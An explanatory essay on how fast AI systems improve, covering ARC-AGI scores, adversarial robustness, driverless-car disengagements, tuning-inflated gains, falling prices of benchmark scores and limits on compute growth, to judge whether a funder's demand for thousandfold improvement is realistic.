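In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet published a set of puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, to test whether a program can work out a rule it has never met. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, usually three. The same hidden rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second, and the solver has to apply that rule to a new grid. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026), every puzzle has a different rule, so memorizing answers is useless, and the rules involve only ideas that small children have, such as counting and simple shapes. Two people who tried the private puzzles scored 97% and 98%. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* cites a study of a less selected group, 1,729 online workers, who averaged 64% on a public set.

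| System | Year | Score on ARC-AGI-1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 0% |
| Winner of the first contest, without a neural network | 2020 | about 20% |
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 5% |
| o3 preview, 6 attempts per puzzle | 2024 | 75.7% |
| o3 preview, 1,024 attempts per puzzle | 2024 | 87.5% |
| GPT-4.5 | 2025 | about 10% |
| o3 as released | 2025 | 60.8% |
| Tiny Recursive Model, 7 million parameters | 2025 | 45% |

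The scores come from different sets of puzzles, so only large gaps between them are meaningful. GPT-4 used about 65 times as much training compute as GPT-3 and still scored near zero. *The ARC-AGI Benchmark*, a blog post, reports scores barely above zero after a 50,000-fold increase in scale. That comparison must start from models much smaller than GPT-3, because 50,000 times GPT-3's compute would be about 1.6 × 10²⁸ FLOP, about 30 times the largest known training run. GPT-4.5, a far bigger model than its predecessors, reached only about 10%, according to The Decoder.

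The 2020 winner used brute force, combining simple, hand-written grid operations until some combination reproduced the examples. In 2024 Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, got GPT-4o to score about 50% on public puzzles in a similar way. The model wrote thousands of short programs for each puzzle, and the researchers kept those that gave the right output on the examples. The researchers did not change GPT-4o's weights, so the improvement came entirely from how they used it.

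OpenAI's o3 learned to do something comparable on its own. Its developers trained it to write out a long chain of reasoning before answering, so it can try an idea, detect a mistake and start again. *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), published by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, put the cost per puzzle at about $26 with six attempts and $4,560 with 1,024, compared with about $5 for a person. The more expensive setting used 172 times as much computation and roughly halved the failure rate, from 24.3% to 12.5%.

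ARC Prize argued that no amount of extra compute would have taken GPT-4 to these scores. Nobody has run that experiment, but later models' results support the claim. In ARC Prize's *We tested every major AI reasoning system. There is no clear winner* (June 2025), the large models Grok 3 and Llama 4 Maverick scored 5.5% and 4.4% without extended reasoning. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the newest models still did poorly on the 2019 puzzles when they could not reason at length.

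Very small networks provide further evidence that a suitable method was missing. CompressARC, a 2025 system with only 76,000 parameters, starts from random weights for each puzzle and trains on that puzzle alone. It solved 20% of the evaluation puzzles, taking about 20 minutes for each on a consumer GPU. At that chip's full rated speed of 29 trillion operations a second, one puzzle takes at most

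29 × 10¹² × 1,200 seconds ≈ 3.5 × 10¹⁶ FLOP

which is less than a tenth of what AlexNet needed. One of AlexNet's GPUs could have done the work in about six hours. All 400 puzzles together take less than a millionth of GPT-4's training compute. The hardware of 2012 was therefore sufficient for a score of 20%, although nobody then knew this method.

Scale still contributed to o3, because its reasoning builds on a large language model, and training it to reason takes further computation and many problems with answers that a program can check. OpenAI had also trained the preview version on three quarters of the public training puzzles. Chollet and colleagues found signs that other companies' models had seen such puzzles too. For example, one Google model used the test's own numbering of colours in its reasoning, though the question didn't mention it. Chollet and colleagues could not say how much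 this familiarity raised the scores.

Two harder versions have followed, and programs have largely solved both. ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, uses the same kind of grids with more complicated rules. The best score in ARC Prize's results that June was 8.6%, and the best contest entry that November reached 24%. On December 4, 2026, the foundation announced that four teams had passed 85%. The winner scored 91.25% with freely available models and no internet connection, according to its press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*.

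ARC-AGI-3 consists of small games without instructions, so the player has to discover both the rules and the goal. The leading models scored below 1% in March 2026. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that by September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only its own notes, and 99.9% when the surrounding software also preserved its earlier reasoning. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 70.3% and 100% under the same two conditions (Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*). Preserving a model's earlier reasoning involves no training. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a similar gain for an earlier model from keeping its reasoning and condensing long histories.

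### Pictures altered to fool a network

A network that labels ordinary photographs almost perfectly can fail on altered copies that look the same to people. An attacker makes these copies by using the calculation that adjusts the weights during training to find pixel changes that increase the error. Researchers described these adversarial images in 2013. The usual test uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten categories, and lets the attacker shift each colour value by up to 8 steps on a scale from 0 to 255. Robust accuracy is the share of pictures that the network still labels correctly.

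An ordinary network scores close to zero on this test. The most successful defence, adversarial training, finds a damaging change to each training picture and teaches the network the right label for the altered copy. In 2017, Aleksander Madry and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology used seven rounds of attack on each CIFAR-10 picture, so training took about eight times as much computation.

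| Year | Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 44% | Adversarial training |
| 2019 | 59.5% | 500,000 additional unlabelled pictures |
| 2023 | 71% | Computer-generated pictures and better network designs |
| 2024 | 73.7% | More training, and a better balance between network size and data |
| 2024 | 75.3% | Filtering weak signals inside the network |

The failure rate on pictures altered by an attacker fell from 56% to about 25% in seven years, a factor of 2.3. Networks had reached 99.5% accuracy on the unaltered pictures by 2020. On ImageNet, the best accuracy under attack in 2024 was about 62%, even though that test lets the attacker change each picture only half as much.

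Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, fitted scaling laws to adversarial training and found that extra computation helped less than it does in ordinary training. They also had trouble reproducing some of the best published techniques exactly. Earlier claims were even less reliable. In 2018 Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine new defences presented at a leading conference. Seven worked mainly by making the attacker's calculation harder, and better attacks defeated six completely and the seventh partly.

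One obstacle was a shortage of data. The extra pictures used in 2019 brought a large gain, and *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) reached 73.7% by training on 500 million samples. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training pictures, so an image generator had to supply most of the variety. A network trained only on generated pictures reached 71.7%. Some earlier computation had also been wasted, since a network with 79 million weights scored about one point higher than the previous record-holder, which had 267 million, with the same amount of training computation.

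Further gains of the same kind would not bring the score close to 100%. The fitted curve in that study levels off near 90%, and people also got only about 90% of the attacked pictures right, because some alterations make a picture look like something else. A funder who asked for a hundredfold reduction in failures on this test would be asking for more than people can do. Robustness also lowers accuracy on unaltered pictures. The 73.7% network mislabelled 6.3% of them, over ten times as many as the best ordinary networks.

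### Driverless cars

In the mid-2010s, several companies expected to have driverless cars within about five years, but they missed the dates they had set. Ford said in August 2016 that it would have driverless cars carrying paying passengers in large numbers by 2021. A month later John Zimmer, a co-founder of the taxi company Lyft, predicted that such cars would provide most of its rides within five years. In October, Elon Musk said a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017.

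California requires companies testing self-driving cars to report disengagements, which are occasions when a test driver takes over because the system has failed or safety requires it. Google's project, which became Waymo in 2016, made substantial progress by this measure.

| Report | Miles driven | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 424,331 | 341 | 1,244 |
| 2016 | 635,868 | 124 | 5,128 |
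| 2019 | 1,454,137 | 110 | 13,219 |
| 2020 | 628,839 | 21 | 29,945 |

This is a 24-fold improvement in five years, or 1.4 orders of magnitude. The measure is rough because companies choose their own roads and have some freedom in deciding which interventions to count. Even so, the software clearly improved, but it remained far from good enough to go without a driver in most places. At the end of 2020, Waymo offered driverless rides to the public only in part of the Phoenix area.

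In 2019 Tesla introduced a computer in its cars that processed 21 times as many camera images per second as the one it replaced. Tesla's cars still needed an attentive driver at the end of the decade.

Driverless taxis are now an ordinary service in some places. *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) reports that Waymo was open to the public in 14 cities in September 2026. Waymo completed 1.53 million rides in California that month, about 51,000 a day (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). In 2018 the company had announced plans for up to 20,000 cars within a few years, enough for about a million trips a day. The California figure is about a twentieth of that, though it leaves out Waymo's other cities. Waymo's cars drive nearly half their miles in the state without a passenger, so the service is less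 efficient than the number of rides suggests. Among its competitors, Ford closed its driverless-car venture in 2022, and General Motors stopped funding its taxi service in 2024.

The driverless cars that do operate have a good safety record. Waymo's researchers compared 56.7 million driverless miles, up to January 2025, with human driving in the same cities and found about 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries (95% interval: 39% to 99%). The interval is wide because such crashes are rare.

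### Why a lower failure rate is harder to get than cheaper computation

Anyone can check whether a calculation has become a thousand times cheaper by running the old and new versions and comparing their answers and costs, perhaps within a day. Checking whether a car's failure rate has fallen to a thousandth of its old level takes far longer, because failures are so rare.

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, calculated the distance in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American drivers had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If a driverless car had the same rate r, its chance of covering n miles without a death would be e⁻ʳⁿ. To be 95% confident that the true rate is lower, a tester needs a run without any deaths that is long enough to bring this chance down to 5%:

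n = 3.0 ÷ (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover the distance. If anyone died in that time, the cars would need to drive further. After a major change to the software, it would also be unclear whether the earlier miles still counted.

Learning from failures also becomes harder as they become rarer. A fleet that makes one serious error every million miles has to drive 100 million miles to collect a hundred examples. If errors become ten times rarer, it has to drive a billion. Thompson and colleagues argue on theoretical grounds that a tenfold cut in error takes at least 10,000 times the computation, but they assume that enough examples are available, which may not be true for the rarest events on the road.

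More computing power does help indirectly, because it lets engineers run more simulated miles, replay near misses with small changes and fit larger networks into the car. But simulation helps only with situations that someone has thought to include or that the fleet has recorded, and the same program makes the same mistakes on a faster chip. In the 2010s, driverless cars mainly lacked experience of rare events and a way to show that they could handle them, and Waymo needed years of driving to get both.

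Machine learning systems can become useful much earlier on tasks where occasional errors are acceptable. Readers may still want a translation program that gets one sentence in twenty wrong, but a self-driving car that mishandled one junction in twenty would be unusable, and even one in 20,000 would be far too many.

### Gains that disappeared under equal tuning

In some fields, published scores rose steadily while the methods behind them hardly improved. A researcher who proposes a new method usually spends a lot of time tuning its settings, such as the learning rate, but often copies the older method's score from an earlier paper. This gives the new method an advantage unrelated to its design.

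Gábor Melis, Chris Dyer and Phil Blunsom tested this for language models in *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models* (2017). They compared the LSTM, which dates from 1997, with two recent designs that had beaten it, using an automatic search to find good settings for each. They used Penn Treebank, a small collection of newspaper text. Scores are given as perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better. A model with a perplexity of 60 is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 60 equally likely words.

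| Design | Earlier published perplexity | Perplexity with equal tuning, 24 million weights |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 78.4 (2014) | 58.3 |
| Recurrent highway network | 65.4 (2016) | 62.2 |
| Design found by Neural Architecture Search | 62.4 (2016) | 59.7 |

When all the designs were tuned equally, the oldest, the LSTM, moved from last place to first. Google had used a great deal of computation to search for a design to replace it, but the one it found performed slightly worse. Some of the progress was real, since the LSTM's perplexity fell from 78.4 to 58.3 (lower is better). That gain came from careful settings and better ways to stop a network from memorizing its training text, which worked on both old and new designs.

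Larger gains in language modelling needed a different design and much more text. In 2020, GPT-3 reached a perplexity of 20.5 on the same collection without any training on it. Its loss was about one nat lower than the tuned LSTM's, whereas the three designs in the 2017 comparison were within 0.07 nats of one another. GPT-3's design, the Transformer, also appeared in 2017, when a researcher looking only at that comparison might have concluded that the choice of design no longer mattered.

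*Are GANs Created Equal?* (2018), by Mario Lucic and colleagues at Google, found a similar pattern in image generators. In a generative adversarial network (GAN), one network makes pictures while a second, trained against it, tries to tell them from real ones. Researchers had proposed many changes to the original 2014 method. The study compared seven versions on four image datasets, tried many settings for each and repeated the best runs. Reproducing all the experiments would take nearly seven years on a single GPU.

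With enough tuning, most versions of generative adversarial networks reached similar scores. On CIFAR-10, a version of the original method scored 58.5 and the best newer one scored 55.2 on a measure of the distance between generated and real pictures, where lower is better. Some newer methods did much better on photographs of faces, but none consistently beat the original across the four image collections tested. Lucic and colleagues also showed that a worse method with a larger tuning budget can beat a better one with a smaller budget. A paper's best score therefore gives little information about its method unless the paper also reports the number of attempts.

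The GANs were also too small. Later in 2018, Andrew Brock and colleagues at DeepMind and Heriot-Watt University trained GANs with two to four times as many parameters and eight times as many pictures per training step. Together with changes that kept training stable, this improved the best distance score on ImageNet from 18.6 to 7.4. In 2021 OpenAI researchers did better again with diffusion models, which turn random noise into a picture in many small steps. Progress required more scale and then a different method, and the many small variations on the original GAN provided neither.

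The evidence of progress was weaker in metric learning, which trains a network to turn similar pictures into similar lists of numbers, so that a user can search for more pictures of the same bird or car. Papers from the late 2010s reported large advances, sometimes more than double the accuracy of methods from a decade earlier. *A Metric Learning Reality Check* (Musgrave, Belongie and Lim, 2020) found that some of these papers had compared a new method on a strong network, such as ResNet-50, with an old method on a weaker one. Many had also chosen their settings based on accuracy on the test pictures, which inflates the score.

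Musgrave and colleagues gave every method the same network and the same search for settings, and kept the test pictures separate. The contrastive loss, a method from 2006 that pulls matching pictures together and pushes others apart, found a bird of the right species on the first try about 68% of the time, and none of the newer methods did better. On cars, the best newer methods reached about 85.5%, against about 82% for the old one. The improvement on these two collections over more than a decade was between zero and four percentage points. Most of the rest of the reported gain came from better image networks developed for other purposes.

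A close variant of the contrastive method succeeded soon afterwards, when OpenAI trained it on far more data. CLIP, published in 2021, learned to match 400 million pictures with their captions. It equalled the original ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet without training on any of the 1.28 million labelled pictures that ResNet-50 had used.

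## Is it realistic to ask for a hundredfold to ten-thousandfold improvement?

At the pace of the 2010s, the cost of matching an existing result falls a hundredfold in about five years and ten-thousandfold in about eleven, even if a laboratory's budget never grows. It is usually far harder to cut a system's errors, or the data it needs, by a factor of a hundred. Whether a funder's demand is realistic therefore depends on what has to improve, by what date, and compared with which system.

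### Waiting times at past rates

The table converts the main growth rates into waiting times. The rates for chips and methods are mostly from the 2010s, while those for training compute and prices are from the 2020s.

| What improves, and how fast | Years to 10× | Years to 100× | Years to 1,000× | Years to 10,000× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip price-performance, doubling every 2 years | 6.6 | 13.3 | 19.9 | 26.6 |
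| Methods, halving the compute needed every 16 months | 4.4 | 8.9 | 13.3 | 17.7 |
| Chips (2 years) and methods (16 months) together | 2.7 | 5.3 | 8.0 | 10.6 |
| Methods, halving the compute needed every 8 months | 2.2 | 4.4 | 6.6 | 8.9 |
| Training compute of leading language models, 5-fold a year | 1.4 | 2.9 | 4.3 | 5.7 |
| Price of a fixed benchmark score, falling 13-fold a year | 0.9 | 1.8 | 2.7 | 3.6 |

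Chips that double in price-performance every two years improve 1.41-fold a year, and methods that halve the compute needed every 16 months improve 1.68-fold a year. Together they give a gain of 1.41 × 1.68 = 2.38-fold a year with no rise in spending. At that rate, a hundredfold gain takes 5.3 years. It would have taken 8.9 years if only methods had improved and 13.3 if only chips had. The exact pace of chips doesn't change the combined rate much. If their price-performance doubled every two and a half years, a hundredfold gain would take 5.8 years and a ten-thousandfold gain 11.6.

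Together, chip improvements and the eight-month halving would bring a ten-thousandfold gain in 6.6 years. A laboratory with a constant budget should not count on that, because much of the measured gain went to organizations whose training runs were growing. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that better methods gave a laboratory with a small budget about a 20-fold gain over a decade. Better chips gave another 32-fold, for a total of about 640-fold. At that pace, a hundredfold gain takes about seven years and a ten-thousandfold gain about fourteen.

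Training compute grew 5-fold a year mostly because rich companies spent more, so that rate doesn't measure improvement in what a dollar buys. The 13-fold rate already includes the effects of chips, methods and competition between sellers, so multiplying it by any of the other rates would count the same gains twice.

### The falling price of a fixed score

Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, estimated the 13-fold rate with Luke Emberson, a colleague at Epoch AI. They chose fixed scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill such as chess, then looked for the cheapest model that could reach each score at successive dates over about three years. The lowest price fell by about 47% a quarter, or about 13-fold a year (1 ÷ 0.53⁴). Prices fell 16- to 19-fold a year on mathematics and 7- to 10-fold on games.

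*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) gives an example from GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level physics, chemistry and biology. In January 2025 OpenAI released a reasoning model that could score 75% for about 30 cents a question. Just under 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question, a 725-fold fall in price. The 75% seems to be adjusted for lucky guesses, since Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* gives the raw score as 81.25%, which is what a candidate would get by knowing three quarters of the answers and guessing the rest from four options.

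This fall was unusually fast; at the average rate, the price would have dropped only about 47-fold in 18 months. Prices fall fastest just after a model first reaches a given level of performance, by 66% a quarter, or 75-fold a year. Two years later, they fall by 32% a quarter, or 4.7-fold a year. At that rate, a further thousandfold fall would take about four and a half years. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can charge a premium for a new level of performance until competitors match it. If so, part of the early fall comes from shrinking profit margins, and the computation needed has fallen by less than the price.

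The price of a benchmark score can also fall without a matching gain in usefulness, because developers may tune cheap models to equal expensive ones on well-known tests but not elsewhere. According to Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless*, Emberson and Roodman acknowledge this possibility but argue that it can't explain the whole fall. That seems right for a drop of this size, though it doesn't show how much of the drop carries over to ordinary work. According to Epoch AI's *Publications* page, Epoch AI tested six models in November 2026 on tasks from its own office, including the two that lead its general index of capabilities, and none met the standard it expects of employees.

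A reader of Roodman and Bye's summary objected that investors' money lets AI companies sell below cost, so the price could fall faster than the technology improves. Another reader expected the price of finished work to fall much more slowly than the price of a test answer, because finished work also requires retries and someone to check the result.

The prices customers pay have fallen more slowly. Ramp, a company that handles corporate spending, found that the average price American businesses paid per million tokens fell from $1.15 in March 2026 to 68 cents by about September, as Fortune (2026) reported. That is a 41% fall in roughly two quarters, whereas a decline of 47% a quarter would have produced a 72% fall. The two figures measure different things, because Ramp's average covers whichever models the businesses chose and doesn't hold quality fixed. A company that keeps moving to better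 models may see little change in its bill.

*The Price of Progress* found a slower and less certain decline in price at fixed quality. The researchers calculated the price of running each model on a benchmark by multiplying the tokens it used by the lowest market price per token, using prices from April 2024 to November 2025. They kept only the models that had a better score or a lower price than any earlier one. They then fitted an equation that predicts the logarithm of the price from the score and the date, so the effect of the date gives the fall in price at a constant score.

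| Benchmark | Yearly fall in price | 90% interval | Years to 1,000× at the central rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 5.3× | 2.4× to 11.5× | 4.1 |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 11.7× | 5.3× to 25.9× | 2.8 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 4.7× | 0.7× to 32× | 4.5 |

The software estimate uses only 13 data points, and its interval includes a rise in prices. The result also depends on which models are included. Among all freely downloadable models, including those that were never the best value, the price of a given GPQA score fell only about 1.2-fold a year, less than cheaper chips alone should have achieved. The researchers think many developers were pursuing other aims, such as faster answers. Like Roodman and Emberson, they found that prices fell fastest at high levels of performance. The price fell 31-fold a year for the highest range of GPQA scores and 1.7-fold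 for the lowest.

An earlier Epoch AI analysis estimated that the price of a given level of performance fell 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the level. It compared prices per token, which exaggerates the saving when newer models use many more tokens before they answer. If the price of a token falls tenfold but a model uses five times as many, the answer is only half as expensive. *The Price of Progress* and the newer Epoch AI study both count the cost of the whole answer, and their rates, roughly 5- to 13-fold a year, are close enough to each other to use for planning. At those rates, a thousandfold fall takes about three to four years.

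Meanwhile, the cost of running the record-holding model on these three benchmarks rose 3-fold to 18-fold a year. On GPQA, about half of the improvement among the best-value models came with higher spending per question. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, distinguishes between the spending needed to reach a fixed score and the score a model reaches when spending is high. The spending needed is finite only if the model can reach the score at all. A funder can't ask for a thousandfold saving on a task that no existing system can do, because there is no price to start from.

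### One demand with four meanings

Suppose a funder asks applicants to beat the state of the art a thousandfold. The demand could refer to cost, scale, errors or data.

There are good precedents for getting the same result for a thousandth of the money. Over seven years, the cost of matching AlexNet fell about 480-fold, and the cost of matching GPT-2 fell about 600-fold. At the combined pace of improvements in chips and methods, with methods halving the computation needed every 16 months, a thousandfold fall takes eight years. The recent price studies suggest that the cost of using a language model, as opposed to training one, falls that much in four years or less.

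Over a project of several years, however, the state of the art will improve. If everyone else's costs fall 2.38-fold a year, they fall 76-fold over a five-year project, so an applicant who delivers a thousandfold saving on today's cost ends up 13 times cheaper than the competition. If the target is a benchmark score whose price falls 13-fold a year, that price will fall about 370,000-fold in five years without the project, and the applicant's system will cost some 370 times as much as the competition. Even at 5-fold a year, the price would fall more than 3,000-fold. The 13-fold rate probably won't last for any one score, given how much it slows after two years, but the funder still needs to name the date of the system that applicants have to beat.

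A thousandfold advantage over other systems available at the same time is much harder to achieve. Most of the large savings in the past came from many changes by many groups. None of the Transformer components that Gundlach and colleagues tested gave even a twofold saving, and the whole switch from LSTMs to Transformers gave an estimated 352-fold saving at the scale of 2023. Optimization software has had larger gains on individual problems, but its average gain over two decades was at most 1,000-fold, even including faster machines.

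For chips alone, the improvement requested is faster than any on record. A thousandfold gain in operations per dollar takes 20 years at a two-year doubling, or about 17 years at Epoch AI's more recent rate of 49% a year. An applicant who proposes such a chip within five years is claiming to make 17 to 20 years of progress in one project. That might be possible for a chip that does a single narrow task, since specialization can bring much larger gains there than in general-purpose hardware, but then the comparison has to use that task.

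Rich laboratories have already increased training compute a thousandfold. Grok 4 used about 1,600 times as much as GPT-3, which came out about five years earlier. If compute keeps growing 5-fold a year, the next thousandfold increase would take 4.3 years and lead to a run of about 5 × 10²⁹ FLOP. If training costs keep rising 3.5-fold a year, spending on a run would increase about 200-fold in that time, from $1 billion to $200 billion, for example. On the curve that Kaplan and colleagues fitted, a thousandfold increase in compute lowers a language model's loss by 29%. Whether an applicant can achieve such an increase depends on how much money they have, and a grant of ordinary size isn't enough.

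By the fourth-power rule of Thompson and colleagues, cutting errors a thousandfold requires at least 10¹² times the compute. Even if compute grew 5-fold a year, that would take 17 years, or 39 with the exponent of nine that they measured on ImageNet. Past improvements on mature tasks have been far smaller than a thousandfold. ImageNet's winning error rate fell 12.5-fold in seven years, and failures on altered pictures fell 2.3-fold in the same length of time. A thousandfold improvement can also be hard to demonstrate. Using Kalra and Paddock's calculation, the makers of a driverless car would need about 275 billion miles without a death to show that it had a thousandth of the death rate of American drivers.

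Errors can fall much faster on tasks that programs have only just begun to solve. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems with computer-checkable answers, the best score rose from 40% at the end of 2025 to 94% by September 2026, so the error rate fell tenfold in about nine months. On the ARC-AGI-3 games, the gap between the leading models and a perfect score shrank roughly a thousandfold in half a year, from over 99 points to 0.1, though the final result came from a setup that preserved the model's earlier reasoning. These gains bring a system from failing at a task to doing it. They are not evidence that a program that already succeeds 95% of the time can soon succeed 99.995% of the time, which is what a thousandfold improvement would mean for most systems in use.

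On Atari games, the number of samples needed halved every 10 to 18 months, so a thousandfold reduction would take 8 to 15 years at that rate. In image recognition, Erdil and Besiroglu's central estimate implies that data efficiency doubled every 2.3 years. A thousandfold gain would then take 23 years, but the estimate was too uncertain to rule out no gain.

A system that has already learned from a great deal of other data can need far fewer examples of a new task. GPT-3 picked up many tasks from a handful of examples, and CLIP needed none of ImageNet's labelled pictures, but both had first learned from enormous collections of text or captioned images. A funder can reasonably ask for a hundredfold or thousandfold reduction in the examples a user has to supply, but the only precedents for such a reduction in all the data a system learns from are a few simulated tasks.

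### What could slow the rates

Growth in training compute is the trend most likely to slow, because it depends on budgets, chip supply and training time, none of which can keep growing at their recent pace for long.

Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI. That is close to $40 billion a year, up from $433 million in 2023, and the figure is growing about 4-fold a year. Three more years at that pace would bring it to about $2.6 trillion a year. The whole industry's investment in AI chips and data centers will approach an annual rate of only $1 trillion in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). That is almost 1% of world output, and it already takes most of the operating profits of the cloud companies that lead the investment.

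The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year, while the compute used in the largest training runs grows 5-fold. Leading laboratories can outgrow the supply for a while by taking a larger share of it. OpenAI and Anthropic together had perhaps 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. Epoch AI calculates that if they start with 20% and grow 4-fold a year while the world total grows 3-fold, their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. After that they can grow only as fast as total supply.

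For training compute to keep growing 4-fold a year, investment would then have to more than double annually from a base of about $1 trillion, which Epoch AI considers feasible only if AI greatly speeds up the economy. If training compute instead grew 2.5-fold a year, a thousandfold increase would take 7.5 years instead of 4.3. Supply is already tight, and the price of renting a GPU for an hour rose about 30% in the first months of 2026. A dollar may therefore buy less computation for a time for laboratories that rent their chips, whatever the long-run trend.

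A data center that draws a gigawatt also takes about two years to build. The largest known data center, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of about 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips, and Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion to reach 3.7 million by January 2028. That is about 2.5 times as much, but training compute would grow 6.5-fold in the 14 months until then if the trend continued. Companies could make up the difference by training one model across several sites or by giving a larger share of each site to a single run.

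The length of training runs has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020 and accounts for about a third of the growth in scale since 2018, according to Epoch AI. This can't continue indefinitely. As Epoch AI's *The Longest Training Run* explains, a very long run loses to one that starts later with better chips and methods. Suppose a team has to finish by a fixed date, and chips and methods together improve by a factor of g each year. If the team starts T years before the deadline and keeps the chips and methods it started with, then

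effective compute at the deadline ∝ T ÷ gᵀ

Starting a training run earlier gives it more time before a fixed deadline but means using older technology. The best length in years is T = 1 ÷ ln g, where g is the combined yearly improvement factor for chips and methods. Epoch AI's central estimates are 1.35-fold a year for chips and 3-fold a year for methods, so g is 4.05 and T is 0.715 years, or 8.6 months. A two-year run would achieve less than half as much by the same deadline.

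Given the uncertainty in the rates, the limit on the length of a training run is between about 6 and 14 months, and leading laboratories will probably reach it around 2027 (range 2025 to 2029). If runs stopped getting longer and nothing else changed, growth in training compute would fall from 5-fold to about 3.6-fold a year, and a thousandfold increase would take 5.4 years. Companies could offset this by using more chips at once, but that would further strain budgets and chip supply.

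None of these limits implies a sudden stop. Epoch AI points out that constant spending would still add chips every year, and that companies can keep improving methods with a fixed amount of compute. The limits therefore threaten cost reductions less than they threaten growth in scale. They could still slow cost reductions, because laboratories use large runs to find and test many methods, and some of the most important methods save more as runs get larger. If scale grows more slowly, the measured pace of improvement in methods will probably fall too.

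### How earlier forecasts turned out

In July 2018, Carey estimated how long training compute could keep growing tenfold a year, the rate OpenAI had just reported. The largest experiment then cost about $10 million, and on that trend the figure would rise tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. Carey assumed that a company could spend at most $20 billion on one experiment, roughly the annual research budget of Amazon or Google, and that the US government could spend $200 billion, or 1% of national output. Companies would reach their limit in about 3.5 to 4.5 years and the government in five to six. Even if hardware unexpectedly became a thousand times cheaper, the trend would last only three or four years longer.

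Carey was right that the trend couldn't last, but it ended long before anyone reached those limits. By May 2020 the trend implied an experiment costing $200 million to $400 million, but GPT-3 cost an estimated $4.6 million. Carey also calculated that companies would hit the $20 billion limit around early 2022, when their largest run would use 13 million petaflop/s-days. Epoch AI's compute figure for Grok 4, from 2025, is less than half of that. Carey had warned that the dates were upper bounds and that growth might stop sooner if the research proved less useful.

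Carey's spending limits now look too low. Anthropic's yearly spending on compute is twice the limit for one experiment by a company, although that spending covers serving customers as well as training. The industry's annual investment is about five times the limit for the US government.

Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, told a congressional committee in 2018 that he expected the trend to continue for five years with existing hardware technology. If it had, training runs would have reached about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP by mid-2023. GPT-4, released in March of that year, used about a thousandth as much. The rate measured over the previous five or six years was a poor guide to the next five because it included a one-time jump in spending.

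*The Colliding Exponentials of AI*, a blog post from 2020, forecast each source of growth separately for the decade to 2030.

| Source | Forecast gain, 2020 to 2030 | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Methods | 100× to 1,000× | The 16-month halving found on ImageNet, with an allowance for new designs |
| Budgets | 1,000× to 10,000× | Training runs of $1 billion to $10 billion |
| Hardware | 8× to 13× | A slower version of Moore's law |
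| Total | 800,000× to 130 million× | The three gains multiplied |

Larger budgets and better hardware together give 8,000-fold to 130,000-fold more training compute by 2030. Epoch AI's trend for the leading language models had reached about 10,000-fold by November 2026, and at 5-fold a year it would pass the top of that range in 2028. The forecast for training compute was therefore somewhat low, but much closer than extending the 3.4-month doubling would have been.

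Whether the forecast for methods was too low depends on how one measures progress. Extrapolated over ten years, Patel and Han's small experiments give about 90-fold, a 16-month halving time gives 180-fold, and Epoch AI's central estimate of 3-fold a year gives 59,000-fold. Even the low end of Epoch AI's range, 2-fold a year, gives slightly over 1,000-fold. The post's author later added a note expressing less confidence in algorithmic progress. One reader had objected that speeding up a solved task is much easier than solving a new one, because researchers already know what a good solution looks like. This is a good reason not to treat any of these figures as a forecast of new abilities.

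Recent forecasts of benchmark scores have mostly been too low. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) checked about 18 months of predictions by researchers, the public, company leaders and "superforecasters", who have an excellent record of predicting world events. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd, a writer on AI who had been more optimistic than most forecasters, predicted in August 2025 that models would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. Models passed 32% within months and reached 94% more than three years before 2030.

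Todd gives two reasons for having been too cautious. In early 2025 it was unclear whether a recent acceleration would last, so Todd's forecasts often fell about halfway between the old trend and the new one. Todd also hadn't fully appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark can represent as much progress as one from 10% to 20%. A funder who sets a target in points on a benchmark that current systems have barely begun to solve could make the same mistakes and choose a target that is far too easy.

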